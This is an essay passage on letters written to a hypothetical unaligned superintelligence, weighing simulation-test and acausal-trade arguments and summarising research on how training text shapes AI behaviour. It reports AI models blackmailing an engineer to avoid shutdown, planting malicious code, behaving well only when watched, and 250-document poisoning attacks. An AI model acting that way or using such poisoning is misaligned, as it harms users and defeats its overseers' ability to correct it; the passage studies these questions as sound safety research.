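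In 2022 Soares argued against relying on this kind of trade. An AI that understands acausal cooperation would still cooperate only when the other side's choice depends on its own, because that gets it more paperclips. It would gain nothing by cooperating with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, since the rock does the same thing whatever the AI does. In his view, people who release an AI they do not understand are like the rock, because they would have released a treacherous one just as readily. To bargain with it, they would need to understand its mind well enough to know whether a far more intelligent version would keep its word. Anyone who could do that could probably build a friendly AI instead.

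Soares also doubted that simulations would fool a superintelligence. The real world contains vastly more computing power than any simulation people could run, and an AI might recognise the real world from, for example, the way a stock market responded to superintelligent trades. People also could not reward the AI out of what it had given them. An AI that handed over half the universe and got 1 per cent back would end up with 51 per cent, when it could have kept everything. The AI would also ignore threats, because an agent known to give in to threats will receive more of them.

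Matolcsi accepts most of this but thinks that a more careful proposal avoids it. If humanity one day aligns a superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe, he wants it to spend a small share of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of them, it passes the test if it:

- prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, without otherwise harming people;
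- rewrites its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years;
- does this before it becomes much more intelligent or tries to find out whether its world is real.

An AI that passes receives ten planets in the real universe. One that fails can expect, at best, a server to run on.

The planets give even a paperclip maximizer something real to lose. The AI also has to commit early, so it won't matter if it later becomes confident that its world is real. Soares's doubts about simulations are strongest for those that people could run today, whereas Matolcsi's simulators would have the resources of many galaxies and could tamper with the AI's senses and even its thoughts. The simulators would reward the AI with resources from worlds in which alignment had succeeded, so they could offer more than it gave up. Soares had also objected that people in a successful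 branch could not guess what an AI in another branch wanted, but in Matolcsi's scheme they can find out by examining the simulated AI.

The AI gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in the test, so sparing people pays when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one in eleven. This is much more than one in a million, because ten planets are much less than everything. Matolcsi expects *p* to be high enough because the simulators can run as many tests as they need. Suppose that a share *s* of civilisations like ours succeed and that each runs *N* tests. There are then *sN* simulated AIs for every 1 − *s* real ones, and sparing people pays when

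10*sN* > 1 − *s*.

A successful civilisation gives away 10*N* planets if all *N* of its simulated AIs pass, so it must be willing to give slightly more than (1 − *s*)/*s* planets, where *s* is the fraction of civilisations that succeed. If one civilisation in a hundred succeeds, that is just over 99 planets. If one in a million succeeds, it is about a million planets, still a tiny part of the reachable universe.

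Soares suspected that *s* might be far smaller, because humanity's success or failure may already be almost completely settled. If success now required 75 quantum coin tosses to go the right way, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed. Even with all their matter, the survivors might then be unable to buy one star for everyone else. Matolcsi replied that the relevant branches could have separated from ours 200 years ago, and that the successful civilisation need only be similar to ours. This seems a good reply, because an AI that might be in a simulation cannot assume that its simulators had the same poor prospects as the people it sees.

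The AI may also lose more than one planet if sparing the Earth delays its expansion into space. Citing the philosopher Toby Ord, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at one part in five billion of the reachable universe, or at most one in a hundred million if aliens are expanding towards us. He thinks enough people would agree to make up for this loss. Anyone who believes value increases in proportion to the number of planets full of happy people would consider this a bad trade, because it gives up several such planets to save one. Matolcsi is willing to make it because he does not want his friends and their children to die.

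Matolcsi does not present the scheme as a reliable defence. The AI might dismiss the idea of simulations, or find too many possible simulators to please. He would give an AI less for each person it killed, but an AI racing its rivals might still use weapons of mass destruction, because winning is worth more to it than ten planets. Soares allowed in the discussion of his essay that survivors might secure an asteroid for people in many of the branches where humanity loses, though he called this "pretty dicey". The two therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Soares makes a strong case against the hope that an AI will share the universe with us, and Matolcsi makes a plausible one that it might leave us one planet, provided that someone in a successful future keeps the promise.

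An AI might not act on its beliefs about what is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, used simulated replays of an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. In these replays, adding evidence that the target was a real person did not make the model attack less often. This shows very little about a superintelligence, which would reason far better and would be pursuing its own goals instead of trying to finish a security exercise.

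### Doubts about its own goals

In their 2020 paper, Miller and colleagues asked readers to imagine that a paperclip maximizer is about to use their atoms but will first let them argue for their lives. Unless they could point out an error in its reasoning, they could only argue that sparing them would eventually mean more paperclips. The letter's arguments from simulations, traps and acausal trade are at least attempts to meet that standard. Most of its other arguments could persuade only an AI that is unsure what it wants or that cares about something besides paperclips.

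The AI may be mistaken about its own goals because of mesa-optimization in its training or, the letter suggests, because it has hidden some of them from itself. For example, an AI that hated seeing a certain piece of text might delete every record of that aversion so that no enemy could use it for blackmail. An AI that is mistaken about its goals might want people alive without knowing it.

The 2020 paper supports part of this by explaining why an AI might change its goals on purpose. Suppose programmers are about to switch off a paperclip maximizer. It could promise to care about their welfare, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, and expects to make more paperclips than it would if they switched it off. This makes sense only if the AI expects the change to serve its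 old goals, cares how others treat it, and can let them see at least part of its utility function. An AI that is by far the most powerful agent would not need to make such a change. Miller and colleagues say in the abstract of the published version that nothing in their analysis weakens the case that advanced AI is dangerous.

A hidden goal could also be worse for people than the AI's known goal. The letter appeals to the AI's human origins, and its makers probably did try to give it goals that were good for people. But a paperclip maximizer's goal is to make paperclips, whatever its makers intended. The argument would influence it only if it doubted that this was its real goal, and then mainly by giving it a reason to wait.

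The suggestion that the AI reset its own score has a similar limitation, because an AI that wants actual paperclips gains nothing by changing the number that counts them. Miller and colleagues made this point in 2020, writing that an AI which tampers with its score must have wanted a high score all along. An AI that wants a high score might accept the letter's advice, but it might also decide to protect that score for as long as possible, and people could threaten it.

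Two other arguments require the AI to care about morality. "An Appeal to AI Superintelligence" suggests that the AI may discover a universal morality through scientific or mathematical analysis, and that this morality might value biological life and forbid needless suffering. It also argues that if the AI is not sentient, its preferences should count for much less than ours, and it should at least wait until people have created a sentient superintelligence. A paperclip maximizer could accept both arguments and still have no reason to act on them, although it might take an interest in morality if powerful aliens did.

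Finally, the letter addresses an AI that believes it shares human values but still wants to exterminate humanity. It asks the AI to consider whether it has "dropped a negative sign somewhere", since nearly everyone wants to live. The 2020 paper describes how a goal could be reversed without a coding error. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both objects equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because they now value the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace more than all the paperclips they would lose. The former paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, although each change seemed like an improvement at the time. It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that its original utility function would score as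 a loss. The letter asks an AI that may have made such an error to talk to people at length before it kills anyone. An AI that started with human values might well agree, but this argument would not work on an AI that was a paperclip maximizer from the start, because it would not have made that error.

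## Reactions since 2023 and the evidence that texts influence AI

Some LessWrong readers who responded to the letter in March 2023 objected to writing to an AI at all. One wrote that a superintelligence would already know every argument in the letter, and compared the letter to a scared dog whimpering before its master. Another repeated a Facebook remark about the futility of "arguing with a steel rolling machine as it grabs your arm". A third thought people should plead with those trying to build such an AI, not with the AI. That complaint would be fair if the letter had replaced other efforts, but Häggström, for one, appealed to both in the same month.

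Others worried that the letter might make things worse. One reader quoted Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called the letter interesting and creative but warned that an AI might take some of its reasons as threats or blackmail. The reader asked for anything of that kind to be removed. That would have meant cutting much of the letter, since the passages on hidden code, testing simulations and watching aliens all tell the AI that someone may punish it. Another reader suggested that people instead promise never to switch an AI off for good, only to slow it down or archive it, so that it would have less reason to resist them. This reader regretted that people had already turned off Sydney.

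One reader, whose anxiety about AI had led to a hospital stay, wrote that the letter's arguments had comforted them.

### From zero to ten per cent

Turchin had put his own message's chance of success at about 1 per cent. He said it would fail on an AI under its creators' tight control, on one designed to ignore arguments from small probabilities, or on one that wrongly believes it is benevolent, such as an AI that fills the world with smiles. It would probably not stop two AIs already at war. In a later discussion on LessWrong, he gave a range of 1 to 10 per cent and argued that a letter is so easy to write that it is a better use of effort than much other work on AI safety.

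His critic there put the chance at "between 0 and 0 percent", rounded to the nearest whole number. The critic thought the letter could matter only if an AI were clever enough to wipe out humanity, failed to think of the argument itself, and yet saw that it was right on reading it.

Turchin agreed about a superintelligence, but replied that he was writing to a Young AI, which would have to make irreversible choices while its abilities were still limited. For example, it would have to choose whether to improve itself quickly and fight people, or improve itself slowly and cooperate with them. He wrote in the message that a superintelligence could reach all his conclusions on its own, but perhaps too late.

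The critic's objection seems too strong here. Recognising a good argument is usually easier than finding one, and a chess player who has overlooked a move may see its point as soon as somebody suggests it. So a letter could probably tell an AI something useful at some stage, but nobody knows how long that stage would last. Turchin himself wrote of an AI's early "days (or minutes)".

Neither man derived his figure from anything, and the gap between the two figures may matter less than it appears to. A text that takes a few weeks to write would be worth writing even at odds far below 1 per cent, if it is not more likely to do harm than good. The risk of harm depends partly on a second way the letter could have an effect.

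### From argument to training data

One commenter in 2023 thought it would be too late to argue with a finished superintelligence, but saw an outside chance that the letter might affect an AI as part of its training data. A model in training learns from the letter as it does from any other text, by getting better at predicting it. A bad argument may therefore shape the model as much as a good one, whereas soundness would matter if an AI weighed the letter while deciding what to do. If training gave the model some concern for people, it would no longer be the indifferent AI the letter addresses.

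In pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous collection of text. Developers may then add midtraining on a smaller, selected collection. Post-training uses examples and rewards to turn the model into an assistant. If most of the training text about AI describes treachery, the model may predict that an AI assistant would be treacherous and behave that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

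Turchin had a similar worry about a Young AI that read stories of AI takeover. He thought it might misread philosophical claims in the same way, such as the claim that human consciousness is an illusion.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this idea. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, on 500 billion tokens of web text, where a token is a word or part of one. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. The other models differed only in what they had read about AI:

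- Removing most text about AI reduced the figure to 31 per cent.
- Adding synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly, at about 1 per cent of the training text, raised it to 51 per cent.
- Adding the same amount about AIs that behave well reduced it to 9 per cent.

The good examples also helped on questions the researchers had written no documents about, where bad choices fell from 40 to 6 per cent. The bad examples made no difference there. When the models had been given the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on good examples made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. After post-training, the model trained on examples of badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one.

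These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the result did not transfer well to a larger one. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, about 340 million tokens. The company then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the original questions, good and bad documents still had the expected effects, though smaller ones. In more realistic conversations, models trained on either kind of document behaved as well as a model trained on neither, or better, and on one test the bad documents helped more. When the models worked as agents, their behaviour did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggested that any text about AI misbehaviour might make the subject more salient to a model, which could then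 learn good behaviour more easily.

Anthropic had better results with a different kind of text. Its earlier models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that the models treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned about AIs in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. The researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents persisted through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

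The later training may explain much of the difference between the two companies' results, because Anthropic's pushed in the same direction as the documents and OpenAI's did not. Anthropic's documents also described a character and its reasons, whereas OpenAI's mostly described choices in particular situations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they have first been trained on different documents about the values they are meant to have. So a text can affect what a model learns from later training, even if it cannot replace that training.

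Further training can also undo the effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest choice always agreed. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheaper crew over the charter's, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The model still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about it. In another experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word while reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew.

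### What this means for the letter

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on "An Appeal to AI Superintelligence" or compared models that have read it with models that have not. Related experiments give some idea of what to expect.

The evidence suggests, first, that the letter probably does little harm by addressing its reader as a possible exterminator. Even thousands of documents about treacherous AIs for each test question had a modest effect, which did not outlast post-training in the main experiment by Tice and colleagues. They did find lasting harm in some models trained on such documents only near the end of training, so some risk remains.

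The letter is also unlikely to do much good in this way, because it lacks what seems to have made the successful documents work. Those documents often described an AI that considers doing something terrible, explains why it won't, and behaves well. The letter gives reasons but leaves the AI's decision open. Baines and colleagues found that describing a rule worked less well than describing it and adding worked examples. On this evidence, a story about an AI that receives such a letter and agrees with it might have worked better. One comment below the letter comes closer to this, as it is written as a reply from an AI called AIDAN that thanks the authors and acknowledges their arguments.

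The kind of reason a text gives may also matter. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples of an assistant resisting temptation, but this reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. Those explanations gave ethical reasons, whereas the letter mostly gives selfish ones. A model trained on the letter might learn that an AI should spare people when doing so benefits the AI.

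Some researchers have avoided direct pleas. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make a model with 8 billion parameters more compassionate by training it on documents in which competent institutions simply take animal welfare into account. They never told the model that it should care about animals, to keep it from copying surface phrases. After about 3,000 documents, it scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers. The comparison is uneven because the documents contained far more text, and the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. They did not test whether direct pleas would have done worse.

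*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments in which GPT-4.1 read 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The model afterwards did the same in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users, and never with polite ones. Models picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled them, so helpful characters influenced them more than dismissive ones. If this also holds for letters, an AI might identify with the paperclip maximizer to whom the 2023 letter is addressed, though a polite assistant may have more in common with the four courteous academics who wrote it.

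The experiments also used far more text than the letter contains. The letter has about 3,000 words, and Tice and colleagues added more than a million times as much. The 100 stories that changed GPT-4.1 came to perhaps twenty or thirty times the letter's length. The model was trained on them after its main training, in a small collection of similar stories, whereas a text on the open web is mixed in with trillions of other words.

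However, the letter's share of those words may not be the right measure of its influence. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) shows that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the same were true of general dispositions, a few hundred good texts might be enough, however large the collection. Whether it is true remains an open question, and a narrow behaviour is probably much easier to plant than a reluctance to exterminate humanity. The letter is also only one document, and copies of it may add little because developers commonly remove duplicates from web text.

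One 2023 reader feared that the letter's argument from simulations would make an AI more deceptive. OpenAI similarly warned that texts about alignment might make models better at noticing tests instead of better behaved. An AI that spares people only because someone may be watching will stop once it is sure that nobody is. A defender of the letter could reply that an unaligned AI has no better motive for sparing people, which is true of the AI the letter addresses but not of a model still in training.

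### An appeal on behalf of the biosphere

In April 2025, Chakrabarti (2025), a doctoral student at Goldsmiths, University of London, published a reworked version of the 2023 letter, *Epistle to the Successors*. It copies some sections word for word and shares the letter's aims of offering arguments that an AI might accept and getting them into training data. Chakrabarti writes that the attempt is probably "quixotic" but perhaps a little more dignified than doing nothing.

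The new version goes further than the original by asking the AI not to "Replace" people, which covers killing or enslaving them, making them suffer much more than they do now, and damaging the ecological conditions they need. It does not object to an AI controlling the rest of the universe, as long as this is very unlikely to harm people in those ways. The broader request partly answers the reader who feared that the original might save lives not worth living, but most of the arguments still give an AI no particular reason to grant it.

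Chakrabarti also argues that people have value because they may be the only beings in the universe, apart from AIs, that create meaning as well as process information. Each generation reinterprets what earlier ones made, and a few people among billions produce unpredictable ideas. An AI might therefore benefit from keeping a kind of mind that works differently from its own. It could also show off the living Earth to any aliens it met. The letter responds to the objection that people have treated weaker creatures badly by saying that humanity is a work in progress and has also produced opponents of slavery and factory farming.

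A paperclip maximizer could use some of this, since a different kind of mind may notice things it misses. But it has no interest in meaning, and near the end Chakrabarti tells the AI that on reflection it would not want a universe of mere "paperclips" either. "An Appeal to AI Superintelligence" tried not to rely on that assumption. Chakrabarti's letter seems better suited to an AI that has absorbed some human values from its training data, which is also the kind of AI a text is most likely to influence.

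Chakrabarti accepts that AIs may one day supersede humanity. The letter's final request is only that the AI wait, perhaps for several hundred years, and consult a good number of thoughtful people first. Chakrabarti also invites the AI to argue for and against the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's idea that a benevolent superintelligence might conclude that it would be kinder for people not to exist. The invitation is intellectually honest, but odd in a text meant to shape the training of an AI that might act on the answer.

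### A letter to whoever runs the simulation

*Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, a successor to the letter, addresses an AI that already has complete power over us. It argues that humanity probably lives in a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer. The paper cites a 2025 essay by Miller and Turchin as earlier work by the same writers, and mentions that one of them co-wrote the 2023 letter.

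Their reason is that we seem to live at a suspiciously convenient moment, just before a biological species creates superintelligence. A paperclip maximizer spreading through space would expect to meet other AIs, and could learn what they are like by simulating the species that build them. By Bostrom's reasoning, if it ran enough of these simulations, we are probably in one.

The 2023 letter was meant to make the AI wonder whether people were testing it, whereas in this text people believe that an AI is studying them in a simulation and that they have to show they are worth the computing power. They offer to look for its blind spots, attack its plans before a real enemy does, and give it practice in negotiating with biological species. They point out that researchers have made AlphaZero-type Go programs blunder by adding one or two meaningless stones. One of the writers recalls that after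 a stroke he felt his thinking was intact, but asked relatives to watch for lapses he might not notice. In return, they want the AI to keep the simulation running and make people more intelligent. They would also welcome a discreet sign that they are right, such as a large improvement in their wealth or health.

The new theory weakens the old argument. Suppose an AI is certain that it is simulated, but thinks that people or their allies run only one in a thousand such simulations and that paperclip maximizers, which do not care how it treats humanity, run the rest. It then has a one in a thousand chance of being in a test of kindness. That would still be reason enough to spare humanity if failing meant losing everything, but not if the reward for passing were the ten planets that Matolcsi proposed. For that reward, the chance would have to be at least one in eleven.

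A familiar objection in the comments on *Dear Paperclip Maximizer* was that an AI clever enough to run such simulations would think of all this itself. The reply was that it runs trillions of them and ignores nearly all the details, so the letter might slightly raise the odds that it notices. A harder objection to answer, also from a commenter, was that any favour the simulator granted would have to be too small to affect history, or it would spoil whatever the simulation was meant to find out. For example, if the AI wanted to know what kind of superintelligence people build when left to themselves, making them all cleverer would change the result.
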